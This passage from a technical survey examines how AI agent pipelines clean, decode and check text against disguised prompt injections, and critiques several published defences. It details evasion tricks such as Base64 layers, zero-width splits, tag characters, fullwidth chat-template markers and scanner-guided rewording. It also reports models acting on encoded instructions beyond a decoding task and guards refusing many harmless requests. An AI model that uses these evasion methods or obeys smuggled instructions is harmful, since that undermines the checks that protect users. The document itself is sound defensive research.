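| `C:\new` | backslash escapes | "C:", a line break and "ew" |
| `page?a=1&copy=2` | HTML entities | `page?a=1©=2` |

The word "password" is valid Base64 because its length is a multiple of four and all its characters are in the Base64 alphabet. A plausibility test rejects the decoded bytes because they start with A5, which cannot begin UTF-8 text. The word "also" is harder to reject because it decodes entirely to printable ASCII.

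If the decoded bytes were random, the chance that all *n* of them were printable ASCII characters would be (95/256)^*n*, because 95 of the 256 possible byte values are printable. For *n* = 6, which corresponds to eight Base64 characters, this is about 0.26%, or 1 in 383. For *n* = 12, or sixteen characters, it is about 0.0007%, or 1 in 147,000. A long page with 10,000 eight-character words and codes would produce about 26 false decodings, while the same number of sixteen-character strings would probably produce none.

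Real text departs from the estimate because letters don't decode to random bytes. The first character in each Base64 group supplies the top six bits of the first byte, and an ASCII byte must start with a 0, so that character must be one of the first 32 in the Base64 alphabet (A to Z and a to f). A lower-case word that starts with any letter from "g" to "z", such as "password", therefore can't decode to ASCII. Across all possible combinations, about one in 1,300 strings of eight lower-case letters decodes to printable ASCII, compared with about one in 135 strings of eight capitals, so serial numbers and product codes in capitals are more likely to cause false decodings than ordinary prose. Words are not random letters, though, so a developer should measure the rate on the kind of text the agent reads.

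A minimum length of sixteen characters would remove most false decodings but would also miss "ZnVuZGluZw==", which has twelve. The decoder could accept shorter strings if they end in equals signs, since ordinary words don't.

Requiring decoded text to be printable ASCII would also miss an encoded Russian sentence. A better criterion is valid UTF-8 that consists mostly of letters, digits and punctuation. The test shouldn't require dictionary words, because a test for English words would have rejected "ZnVuZGluZw==", the first decoding in the "funding" example, and missed the second layer. ROT13 is the exception, because it turns any English sentence into equally printable nonsense, and only a test for words can distinguish the two.

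Since the algorithm keeps the original, a false decoding usually only adds an extra check. Occasionally the decoded nonsense will match a short rule and cause a false alarm. A reviewer can see what happened if the system records which decoders produced the flagged version.

### Inspect the decoded text, but don't forward or execute it

Decoding input over several rounds seems to violate RFC 3986, the standard for web addresses (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005). It forbids software to percent-decode the same string more than once, because a percent sign may be part of the data. If someone searches for the literal text "%41", a browser sends `%2541`, in which `%25` stands for the percent sign. One round of decoding restores "%41", but a second wrongly changes it to "A".

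In 2001, a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server showed how dangerous an extra round of decoding can be. The server decoded an address, checked that it didn't lead outside the permitted folders, and then mistakenly decoded it again before using it. Characters that an attacker had encoded twice were still encoded during the check and became part of the file path afterwards, which let visitors run programs on the server. Microsoft fixed the flaw that May in a bulletin about a "superfluous decoding operation".

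The server used a version of the address that it had never checked. A safety check for an agent should instead examine more versions than any later program will use. Under the rule in RFC 3986, the text sent to the model and its tools should still be decoded only as its format requires. The extra versions are only for the check and can be deleted afterwards.

If a pipeline forwarded the fully decoded text to the model, it could create an attack that wasn't there before. A model might ignore an instruction encoded in Base64 on a web page but follow it in plain English. Decoding can also change a document's structure, for instance when `&lt;` in a programming tutorial becomes `<` and a later program reads the example code as real HTML.

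Sometimes the agent itself needs to decode something, perhaps because the user asked what a string means. For this case, *Agentic AI Defense* proposes labelling the output of any decoding tool, including a Base64 decoder, as "untrusted", along with everything derived from it. The layer that connects the agent to its tools keeps its own record of these labels and blocks critical actions, such as sending email, once untrusted text has entered the context. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it also blocks legitimate tasks. In the paper's tests, only 67% of these finished, until an audited procedure for clearing harmless results raised this to 100%.

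### Reflex-Guard: one round of Base64

Ahmed and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what decoding adds. Their filter, Reflex-Guard, detects Base64 in a prompt, decodes it and marks the result with the word "DECODED". A small language model with 33 million parameters then converts the prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

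The filter caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts with the decoding step and 7 without it. Decoding raised the average estimated probability from 0.09 to 0.63. The whole preprocessing stage, which also checks for two other kinds of attack, added less than 0.1 milliseconds per request.

The improvement is large because a classifier that relies on meaning can extract little from a string like "ZnVuZGluZw==". But the test was easy for a decoder, since it used only one layer of a known encoding. The filter's method of detecting Base64 also looks too permissive. The paper's definition counts a prompt as containing Base64 if any four consecutive characters belong to the Base64 alphabet, which is true of nearly every English sentence. The working code presumably has stricter rules, because otherwise it would decode the ordinary word "also" to "j[(".

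The paper's evidence on false alarms is contradictory. In one analysis, none of 2,000 harmless prompts received a probability above 0.027. Elsewhere, the same classifier has a precision of 95.2% at the 0.25 threshold, so about one in twenty of the prompts it flagged was harmless.

The paper's summary pairs a detection rate of 95.9% with a latency of 37.6 milliseconds, but these figures belong to different classifiers, and the latency is the sum of separately timed components. The classifier that reached 95.9% took an average of 69.8 milliseconds from start to finish in one table and 52.9 in another. Both averages are well below the 255 milliseconds given for Llama Guard 2, although that number comes from earlier work and not from a test on the same hardware.

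### Recursive decoding for OpenClaw agents

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends more than one round of decoding. Its 205 attack tests covered the open-source assistant OpenClaw and five products based on it. Attackers could put sensitive instructions into a task description in Base64, hexadecimal or a combination of encodings. The model often decoded them, but filters that matched plain keywords did not detect them. This weakness was clearest in the cloud service ArkClaw.

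The proposed remedy is to decode the input recursively before the agent accepts a task, and to run the safety review on the restored text. A request should get a higher blocking priority if its decoded form involves files, credentials, outbound connections or special privileges. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms, because a decoded greeting needs less scrutiny than a decoded command to read a password file.

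The test results don't show how much this would help. Attacks in the "defence evasion" category succeeded 36% of the time against ArkClaw, 57% against AutoClaw and 18% against MaxClaw, but the category also includes actions such as deleting logs. The recommendation sets no limits on decoding depth or size, which a working version would need.

### Rewriting shell commands without running them

Many agents can run commands in a shell, the text interface of an operating system. A shell combines pieces of text before executing a command, so an attacker has further ways to spell a word. Letting the shell process a command would be the most reliable way to find out what it becomes, but this could execute the attacker's code. Two recent systems instead rewrite the command as text.

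Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a program that examines each action before an agent carries it out and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". Its normalizer has nine rewriting rules, which undo tricks such as these:

| Command | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| `x=fund; echo ${x}ing` | `x=fund; echo funding` |
| `echo 'fun'"ding"` | `echo funding` |
| `echo $'\x66unding'` | `echo funding` |
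| `echo $(printf '\x66unding')` | `echo funding` |

In the last row, the shell would run `printf` and insert its output. The normalizer computes that output from the text alone, but only for `printf` and `echo` with fixed arguments. It leaves any other embedded command unchanged.

AgentTrust checks the original command and every distinct rewritten version against 170 rules, then applies the strictest verdict. Adding a rewriting rule can therefore help detect dangerous commands without hiding any, though it can also cause false alarms. For example, the normalizer decodes hexadecimal escapes inside ordinary quotation marks, which Bash, the most common shell on Linux, leaves unchanged.

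Yang tested AgentTrust's normalizer by switching it off. On 630 scenarios, about 95 of which contained obfuscated commands, AgentTrust failed to stop 54 of 344 dangerous actions (15.7%) without the normalizer and 22 (6.4%) with it. The median time per action was about 2 milliseconds either way. On a separate set of 300 scenarios with few obfuscated commands, the normalizer made no difference.

The 6.4% is probably optimistic. Yang wrote the scenarios after freezing the rules, but then added rules for attacks that got through and retested on the same scenarios. Comparing the runs with and without the normalizer is more informative, since both used the same rules.

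Deeper nesting remains a problem. In four of the 300 scenarios, the normalizer undid only the outer layer of a chain of commands, and it has no rule for Base64. A judge model can catch some of the attacks that the rules miss. When Yang used DeepSeek-V3 to check every action that the rules hadn't blocked, missed attacks on the 630 scenarios fell to 0.3%, but false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8% and each check took about 1.6 seconds.

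*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies less on decoding. Its normalizer for OpenClaw searches a command for signs of obfuscation, including escape codes, embedded commands, empty pairs of quotation marks, and Base64 decoding combined with a pipe, which passes one program's output to another. It removes quotation marks and backslashes, fills in simple variables, and applies the rules to the result. It also scores the command for obfuscation, and if the score is medium or high, the agent pauses and asks the user.

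A command that looks heavily disguised goes to a person whatever it contains, so there is no need to decide how many layers of encoding to undo. But some signs of disguise are common in legitimate scripts, such as embedded commands, which are a standard feature of shell programming.

Zhao and colleagues report results for ClawGuard as a whole, which also includes rules for each task and a check of downloaded skills (reusable instruction files for agents), so the normalizer's contribution is unknown. Averaged over five models, the share of attacks that failed rose from 57% to 87% on a benchmark of malicious skills. On two benchmarks of attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools, it rose from 62% to 90% and from 76% to 94%. In these tests the system automatically refused every action that needed approval, so the results don't account for users approving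 attacks by mistake.

Under the same policy, escalation reduced agents' performance on harmless tasks. Agents kept 87.4% of their normal performance when every approval was refused, and 95.1% when up to three approvals per task were allowed. ClawGuard also used about 5% more tokens. The paper does not report the added delay, which would depend mostly on how quickly the user answers.

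## The order of the steps and which copy each reader receives

A pipeline that cleans once and decodes once will miss some disguised inputs, whichever step comes first, because cleaning can reveal an encoding and decoding can produce characters that need cleaning.

### Why one pass is not enough

The table shows three disguised forms of "funding" and the result of each order of steps. Cleaning here means removing invisible characters and then applying NFKC. Decoding means reversing percent-encoding and Base64.

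| Input | Clean, then decode | Decode, then clean |
|---|---|---|
| `％66unding` (with U+FF05 for "%") | `funding` | `%66unding` |
| `ZnVuZ⟨U+200B⟩GluZw==` | `funding` | `ZnVuZGluZw==` |
| `%EF%BD%86unding` | `ｆunding` | `funding` |

The zero-width space splits the Base64 into pieces of five and seven characters. A strict decoder accepts only lengths that are multiples of four, so it finds nothing until cleaning rejoins the pieces. The percent codes in the last row are plain ASCII, so cleaning doesn't change them, and the fullwidth "ｆ" appears only after decoding.

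The bounded decoding algorithm handles all three inputs because it cleans the text before the first decoding and again after each one. It stops when no step changes the string any more (a fixed point) or when it reaches one of its limits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* recommends the same loop for payment agents, with a new scan at every level. The paper's own scanner was not tested on compound encodings such as double percent-encoding.

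Order also matters for markup filters, which should run after normalization. Suppose a program deletes HTML comments, which browsers don't display, and then applies NFKC. If a comment's angle brackets are fullwidth (U+FF1C and U+FF1E), the first step misses it, and NFKC then turns it into a real comment. Stripping accents similarly turns "≮" (U+226E) into "<" by decomposing it and removing the stroke.

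The order also matters within the cleaning step, where removing invisible characters before applying NFKC prevents some missed matches. In "cafe⟨U+200B⟩◌́", a zero-width space separates the "e" from its accent, so NFKC can't combine them. If the space is removed only afterwards, the accent remains a separate character, and a rule for "café" with a one-character "é" doesn't match.

Lookalike tables should be applied after NFKC. *Attacking Only Half the Data* instead removed zero-width characters, then applied a table of 47 lookalikes, and applied NFKC last. This worked well on texts with inserted zero-width characters, whose similarity to the originals rose from 0.000 to 0.999. But a table that lists only the ordinary Greek omicron would miss the mathematical "𝛐" (U+1D6D0). NFKC would then convert it to the ordinary omicron, which would stay in the text because the table had already been applied.

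Developers can look for such mistakes by cleaning test strings twice and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, the first pass was incomplete. Test strings with invisible characters between a letter and its combining accent, and between lone surrogates, would expose both the "café" problem and the Java function that assembled a new tag character.

### Check last and change nothing afterwards

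The safety check has to come after this loop, and the text must not change between the check and its use. Otherwise the pipeline has the weakness MITRE lists as CWE-180, in which a program validates its input before converting it to canonical form.

One product in MITRE's list of real cases searched URLs for "<" and similar characters before decoding hexadecimal codes, so the encoded versions got through. Another changed the first two letters of a file extension after its security check, which let attackers bypass authentication. MITRE groups CWE-180 with CWE-181, "Validate Before Filter", under a broader weakness called early validation. A program that checks "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding" and then deletes the tag character has the CWE-181 weakness.

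MITRE advises against decoding the same input twice, and RFC 3986 has a similar rule. Neither rules out making extra decoded copies that only the check reads.

Many parts of an agent's code can alter text after the check. They may shorten a long page to fit the context, convert HTML to plain text, or trim white space while building the prompt. These steps should run before the check. To enforce this, the program can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text it approved for the model and compare it with a hash of the text it is about to insert into the context.

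### Giving the model the cleaned text

The simplest design sends the same cleaned text to the check and the model, so the check's verdict applies to exactly what the model receives. A sentence written in tag characters can't influence the model once the program deletes it, even if the check would have missed it. For a short field with a limited character set, such as an order number, I see little reason to do anything else.

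The design fails when the agent has to return text. Many coding agents edit a file by quoting the passage to replace. If the file contains a no-break space and the model received an ordinary one, the quoted passage doesn't occur in the file and the edit fails. Similarly, an agent that sees "file.txt" can't open a file whose name contains the ligature "ﬁ". If the agent rewrites a whole document, it saves the fractions and exponents as NFKC changed them, and the Persian words without the non-joiners that the removal step deleted.

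### Giving the model the original

The second design leaves the model's text unchanged and runs the check on a separate, cleaned copy. The cleaning can be as destructive as the check requires because nothing else uses that copy.

*Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning scanned books that similarly produces two versions of the text. The "soft" version applies NFC and removes zero-width spaces, which scanning software inserts inconsistently, but keeps ligatures, accents and curly quotation marks. The "hard" version applies NFKC, converts every quotation mark to ASCII and puts the passage on one line. The pipeline uses the hard version only to find duplicate passages, and never stores it or shows it to users.

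A duplicate finder can tolerate some mistakes, but if a safety check approves one string and the model receives another, attackers can look for the gap. The inspection copy may lack text the model can read, such as a sentence in tag characters that the cleaning deleted. It may also contain an encoding that the model can decode but the pipeline cannot.

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, measured how models treat text that they decode themselves. Schwarz gave three models a harmless German sentence in Base64, 100 times each, and asked them only to decode it. They decoded it in 299 of 300 trials. With one framing of the task, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp went beyond decoding in 35% of trials, GPT-4o in 24% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8%. When the prompt presented the task as code analysis, no model went beyond decoding in 300 trials.

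These models are old now, and the rates come from one sentence and two framings. The results still show that an encoded instruction can take effect after passing a check, and that the developer's prompt influences whether it does. Schwarz recommends treating decoded text as untrusted until it has gone through the same checks as user input, or stricter ones. With an inspection copy, the check therefore needs the decoded versions even though the model receives only the encoded one.

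### Checking both versions

In the third design, the check runs on both the original and the cleaned text, and the pipeline also examines the difference between them. Schwarz recommends this double check, along with logging every code point that the cleaning drops or remaps and displaying invisible characters in escaped form.

The log preserves evidence that cleaning destroys. The removal step turns "fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding" into the ordinary word "funding", and a reviewer can't tell that someone had split it. A useful log entry would give the code point, its position, the action taken and the source of the text, for example "U+E0020, after character 3, deleted, web page". Even if the check finds nothing harmful in the cleaned text, a hundred such entries from one page are a good reason to distrust the page.

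But cleaning also changes harmless text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaning restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters to their original bytes. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original documents. An alarm triggered by any change would therefore have flagged 3% of those documents even without an attack, and the rate would be much higher on web pages full of no-break spaces.

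Measuring the size of the difference doesn't solve this. SafeHarness, by Lin and colleagues, records an injection if a language model's rewriting changes more than 15% of a text. Applied to Unicode cleaning, such a threshold would miss a hidden sentence of 100 characters on a page of 10,000, a change of about 1%. It would also flag a harmless Japanese receipt printed in halfwidth katakana, because NFKC changes nearly every letter.

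The kind of change is more informative than the number of changes, because one tag character outside a flag emoji is stronger evidence of an attack than hundreds of no-break spaces. Comparing the original and cleaned versions also doesn't reveal disguises that the cleaning leaves in place, since both versions contain them. A second check takes time and produces false alarms of its own.

For most agents, it seems best to give the model a lightly cleaned text, in NFC and without misplaced invisible characters, and to have the check read both this text and a heavily cleaned and decoded inspection copy. File names, and files that the agent will edit, should reach the model unchanged if the check finds nothing suspicious.

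### When the tokenizer changes the text

Even if the check and the model receive the same string, their tokenizers may not produce tokens for the same text. Many tokenizers include a normalizer, which rewrites the text before the tokenizer cuts it into pieces. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization for agents, lists the normalizers of several models:

| Tokenizer | Normalizer |
|---|---|
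| Qwen3-8B | NFC |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V4 | "identity", which changes nothing |
| gpt-oss-120b | none |
| BERT (cased) | text cleaning and special handling of Chinese characters |

*Delta Tokenizer* (2026), which describes another way to speed up tokenization, examined eleven tokenizers. Three apply NFC, two have an empty list of normalizers and six have none. So no large language model in either paper applies NFKC. By contrast, SentencePiece, a tokenizer library used by many multilingual classifiers, applies a variant of NFKC by default.

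If a classifier built with SentencePiece's default normalization screens text for Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's tokenizer converts the fullwidth "ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ" to "funding", while Llama's tokenizer processes the fullwidth letters. This mismatch is fairly safe because the classifier reads the plainer text. But a developer who sees the classifier perform well on fullwidth text might wrongly assume that a keyword filter in the same pipeline is also protected.

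BERT is an older model that developers still adapt into small classifiers. Its text cleaning deletes control characters and, in common implementations, invisible format characters, including tag characters. A sentence hidden in tag characters therefore disappears before a BERT classifier can examine it, but reaches Llama-3.1-8B in full. More training would not help the classifier detect the sentence, because its input no longer contains it. The pipeline has to convert tag characters to visible text before the classifier's tokenizer runs.

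Qwen3-8B's tokenizer converts text to NFC after the check. This turns the kelvin sign into "K" and the Greek question mark into a semicolon, so a pattern rule that reads the raw text could miss either character. This is a small case of CWE-180, easily prevented by normalizing the text to NFC before the check so that the tokenizer's normalizer doesn't change it. NFKC also works because text in NFKC is always in NFC.

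Schwarz also recommends tokenizer parity tests, which compare how different components tokenize the same input. A developer can pass a fullwidth letter, a tag character and U+1E9B through each tokenizer, convert the tokens back to text and see what changed. The test should use the tokenizer as the program loads it, because a single file may not contain all its settings. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, *Delta Tokenizer* found 26 special strings in the tokenizer file and seven more in a separate configuration file.

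Those special strings create another problem of order. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark, for example, where the user's turn begins. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 256 widely downloaded tokenizers and found that all of them convert the text of a reserved token into the token itself, even when that text occurs inside a message. All 256 had a setting meant to prevent this, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it on.

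NFKC can create such a marker by turning fullwidth characters into the exact ASCII string the tokenizer matches. If the model receives NFKC text, the program has to neutralise markers after normalization. It should also clean each message before the chat template adds the genuine markers, because afterwards it is hard to determine which ones came from the template.

### Text that comes together later

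A pipeline may clean and check each piece of text correctly and still miss something that appears only when the pieces are joined. The simplest case is a word split across two fields, such as "funding" with "fun" at the end of a product's title and "ding" at the start of its description. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* only partly caught identifiers split across fields, and the paper recommends reassembling the fragments before scanning.

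Joining two normalized strings can also produce text that is not normalized. As the Unicode Consortium explains, "a" followed by a combining circumflex is not in NFC, even if the two characters come from separate strings that were. Korean letters can likewise combine into one syllable across a join. A program only needs to renormalize the characters around the join. Cutting a normalized string doesn't cause this problem, because any part of it is still normalized.

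An agent often receives text in chunks, for instance while a tool is still running. The program can't finish normalizing the end of a chunk, because the next one may begin with a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium's rule for buffers is to hold back the last character with the quick-check value "yes", along with everything after it, until another such character arrives. The program then normalizes and releases the text before the new character.

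A chunk boundary can also split a character. In UTF-8, "é" is the two bytes C3 A9, and if a chunk ends between them, neither byte is valid alone. A decoder that drops invalid bytes would lose the letter and join the characters on either side of it. The program should use a decoder that holds the bytes of an unfinished character until the next chunk arrives.

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenizers unavoidably let models generate invalid UTF-8. The Unicode standard warns against silently dropping invalid sequences, and the paper applies this warning to programs that run model-written code, where the text on either side of a dropped sequence could join into a different command. An agent should therefore convert a tool call to valid text before checking it, and execute only the version it checked.

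A chunk boundary can split a Base64 string just as the zero-width space does in "ZnVuZ⟨U+200B⟩GluZw==", so decoding has to come before chunking. Classifiers with a limited input length still need the text in chunks. For pattern rules, the chunks should overlap by one character less than the longest pattern, which is six characters for "funding". Classifiers have no equivalent formula because an instruction can extend over several paragraphs, but an overlap of a few sentences would catch most short instructions.

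The program should therefore check each item when it arrives, to identify the source of any problem, and check the assembled context before the model runs, to find text split across items. Rereading a long context at every step would be slow, so the program could run fast pattern rules on the new text plus the end of the earlier text, and call the classifier less often. Searching a copy without the labels and line breaks between fields also helps, because these would otherwise separate the parts of a split word, such as "fun" and "ding".

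### Cleaning at every entry point

SafeHarness is a useful example of where to put these steps because it builds its defences into the program that runs the agent. It filters the user's task and the conversation history before the first call to the model, and it filters tool outputs and retrieved documents before adding them to the context.

SafeHarness's filter has three stages. It first removes invisible characters and HTML comments and applies NFKC. It then searches for known injection phrases. Finally, it sends suspicious text to a judge model, which keeps the facts and removes instructions. The agent's model receives the result, so SafeHarness follows the first design. Lin and colleagues mention comment removal before they mention NFKC. If the code runs in that order, a comment with fullwidth brackets would survive the first stage.

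Each piece of text also gets a label with its source and a trust level, which by default is "medium" for user input and "low" for tool output. If the filter detects an injection, it marks the text as untrusted, and the agent's next action gets a stricter check. Labels like these address what Schwarz calls trust inheritance, in which one component accepts another's output without checking it.

SafeHarness protects tool descriptions with cryptographic signatures instead of the filter. It signs each description when the developer registers the tool and verifies the signature before every use. This detects later tampering. However, a description that already contained hidden text at registration would get a valid signature, so the program should clean and check descriptions before signing them.

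Memory needs a check both when the agent saves a note and when it loads one, because the filter's rules or its Unicode library may have changed in between. Text that the agent sends to tools or other agents is also an entry point for the recipient.

The Unicode Consortium describes several ways to keep text normalized throughout a large system. In one, components mark text as normalized when they produce it, and later components normalize any unmarked text and reject marked text that isn't normalized. This suits agents well, because later components can check the text instead of trusting the mark, and checking is much faster than normalizing.

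The tests of SafeHarness don't show how much normalization contributes, because no configuration removed only the Unicode cleaning. Lin and colleagues compared whole configurations on 200 tasks, first without attacks and then under five kinds of attack. In the simplest agent design with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% without protection to 28.7% with SafeHarness.

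Most of the improvement seems to have come from other parts of SafeHarness. Unsafe behaviour fell from 47.7% to 31.8% even without an attack, when there was no disguised text for normalization to reveal. The sample attacks in the paper's appendix are also in plain English, which NFKC leaves unchanged. Measuring the effect of cleaning would require disguised attacks and two versions of SafeHarness that differ only in that step.

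## What tests of whole pipelines show and which disguises remain

Few tests of complete defences show how much text cleaning contributed, because few compare two versions that differ only in that step. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* makes this comparison for systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages. Normalization mainly reduced attacks with zero-width characters, and it added less than 0.5% to processing time. It could miss lookalikes inside code blocks. The paper credits NFKC, its example of this step, with removing zero-width characters and common lookalikes. NFKC alone removes neither, so other cleaning must account for much of the benefit.

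The larger studies test whole systems, and their headline figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

### An audit of a layered defence

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited CASCADE, their own defence for the Model Context Protocol, by reviewing its recorded decisions on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts. CASCADE's rule engine normalizes text to NFKD, replaces lookalikes, maps digits to letters and runs seven decoders: Base64, ROT13, percent-encoding, octal, hexadecimal, HTML entities and Unicode escapes. It then applies 93 patterns to four versions of the text (original, normalized, with repeated characters shortened, and lower-case). These steps take a median of 0.63 milliseconds in total.

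In the full pipeline, a second stage compares the meaning of the text with that of 565 reference texts. The pipeline then allows the text, denies it or refers it to a person. An optional language model, Llama 3, reviews some of the referrals.

| What ran | What counts as caught | Attacks caught | Harmless texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | flagged | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| Pipeline | referred or denied | 94.8% | 11.7% |
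| Pipeline | denied | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Pipeline with Llama 3 | denied | 42.3% | 4.7% |
| Pipeline, on 1,255 distinct texts | referred or denied | 85.8% | 21.1% |

The 94.8% consists almost entirely of referrals to a person. Without Llama 3, the pipeline denied 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of all texts, a workload few organisations could staff. With Llama 3, referrals fell to 38.6%, but each text it reviewed took about 2.5 seconds longer.

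The test texts also made detection too easy. About two thirds of them consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper appears only with malicious texts or only with harmless ones. A rule that only recognises the four malicious wrappers catches 72.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, which beats the 93 patterns. The last row of the table leaves out wrappers and duplicates, so it is the best guide to performance on new material, but it is still optimistic because the developers built and tuned CASCADE on the same collection.

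One wrapper, which occurs in 826 malicious records, includes the percent-encoded word "ignore". The rule engine flagged only 449 of these records. Assuming the decoder worked, the decoded word alone was not enough for the rules to flag a record, which is sensible for such a common word.

The audit doesn't show how much normalization helped. The pipeline turned out to run a different rule module from the one the authors had described, and they did not examine the patterns in the module that ran. That module alone would have flagged 52.7% of the harmless texts, most of which the later stages cleared. The description of the cleaning and the seven decoders therefore applies only to the rule engine in the table's first row, and nobody ran that engine with the cleaning switched off.

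Other faults came to light because the researchers had kept a record of each decision. A filter meant for the system's output was running on the first 100 characters of the input, where it blocked a harmless question about resetting a forgotten password. Some identical texts got different verdicts depending on whether they came early or late in the run. An earlier version of the paper had presented the rule engine's results as those of the whole system. Only three of the six other defences for the protocol that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed came with a usable false-positive rate, so there is little basis for assuming that CASCADE is unusually flawed.

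### Recovering the text and checking it twice

*Blind, Not Weak*, by Zhang and colleagues, measures the benefit to a pipeline of recovering disguised text before the check, and the downside for harmless users. The study covers jailbreaks of models that read both text and images. Its eleven disguises include formal logic, a classical language, program code and several kinds of text drawn inside pictures. Of the eleven, only Base64 would be on an ordinary decoder list.

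The pipeline therefore uses the protected model as its decoder. The model transcribes any image and restates the request in plain language, and a guard judges the restatement. If the guard passes it, the model answers the original request. A stricter version also runs the guard on the recovered text in its original wording and blocks the request if either check flags it.

The researchers put 100 harmful requests into all eleven disguises and counted a request as successful if any disguise worked. For the cost, they used 300 harmless requests from a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, each as text and as an image. These are the percentages for the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which let through 89% of the harmful requests and refused 26% of the harmless ones when it had no guard:

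| Guard | Attacks that succeed: guard alone | With restatement | With both checks | Harmless requests refused: guard alone | With restatement | With both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49 | 62 | 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44 | 47 | 62 |

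Restatement alone made Llama Guard 3 worse at blocking harmful requests written as program code. It blocked 94% of the originals but only 21% after the model had restated them as prose, apparently because the restatement lost whatever had triggered the guard. This is another reason to check the original as well as the inspection copy.

The double check reduced successful attacks for all five guards, on this model and a second one, but raised wrongful refusals in every combination. No configuration in the main experiment brought the attack success rate down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. In a smaller trial, adding another defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote reduced the attack success rate to 30%, with refusals at 84%.

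These refusal rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests were chosen to be difficult. The models are also small, and each percentage has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 new harmful requests.

Test results for a text-cleaning pipeline depend on how successes are counted. With the best guard alone, the average disguise succeeded about 17% of the time, but 66% of the requests got through in at least one disguise. An attacker can try several disguises, so a filter that handles most of them well may still stop few determined attackers.

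### When the model can't read the disguise either

A model that answers a disguised request harmlessly may have misunderstood it. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, separates such misunderstandings from other harmless answers. Maddula gave each of 300 harmful requests in seven forms to five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, collecting 10,500 responses. A judge model sorted the responses, and a human reader agreed with 93% of the labels in a random sample of 100.

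| Form of the request | Model complied | Safe response | Model misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Lookalikes | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Harmful answers are rare in the Base64 row mostly because the models misunderstood the requests, so a test that counted only harmful answers would overstate the models' safety. Of the 343 requests that models had complied with in plain text, 299 led to misunderstandings in Base64 and only 34 to safe responses. Mistral 7B, for example, wrote that it had decoded a request about attacking a database and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A developer who relied on such misunderstandings for safety could lose that protection by switching to a model that reads Base64 well.

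The models understood nearly all requests disguised with invisible or lookalike characters, while a single foreign character can make a keyword filter miss a request. Cleaning is therefore most useful against these disguises. In these tests the invisible characters came before and after the request, so the result may not hold when they split words.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Several forms also added emoji or a question frame, it included no harmless requests, and Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful answers. Maddula also warns that the judge may have overstated how often the models misunderstood the encoded texts.

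### The 2024 competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of layered filters, a contest at the SaTML conference on secure machine learning. Teams hid a secret in the instructions of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 and protected it with a prompt, a Python filter and a language-model filter. Other teams then tried to extract it. Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once, although only 4% of their 137,063 chats succeeded.

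The contest provides little evidence about cleaning inputs, because its filters changed the model's output, but it illustrates the limits of a decoder list. One winning defence removed the secret in Base64, Base32 and hexadecimal as well as in plain text. Other filters were defeated by a winning attack team that used a code invented for the conversation, which nobody could have put on a list in advance.

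Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, later sorted the successful attacks into four classes: requests written as code, characters given as numbers, split words and misleading context. The thesis concludes that input normalization neutralises all but the last. That is doubtful, because in two of its examples the model's reply contains the secret in disguised form, and input cleaning does not change replies. Maloyan also reports that three layers of defence cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, but does not separate the effect of normalization.

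### A false claim has nothing to normalize

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, which studies the shopping-agent protocol AP2, shows the clearest limit of text cleaning. AP2 produces signed records of the user's request, the cart's contents and the agent's payment. The agent chooses products partly by reading descriptions that merchants write.

The study's input scanner combines keyword patterns, a comparison of meaning, and a search for signs such as the name of a payment tool. It missed instructions in Base64 and percent-encoding but, without a decoder, caught those in HTML entities, comments and code blocks, and those written with disguised characters. Enough of the text probably stayed readable in those cases for one of its methods to work. The paper's table gives no sample sizes, so it shows which disguises the scanner can catch but not how reliably.

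Rewording was harder to catch than most of the encodings. The researchers let two language models see the scanner's verdicts and rewrite malicious instructions in response. The scanner missed 79% of the rewritten instructions for changing the cart and 17% of those for obtaining another user's payment details.

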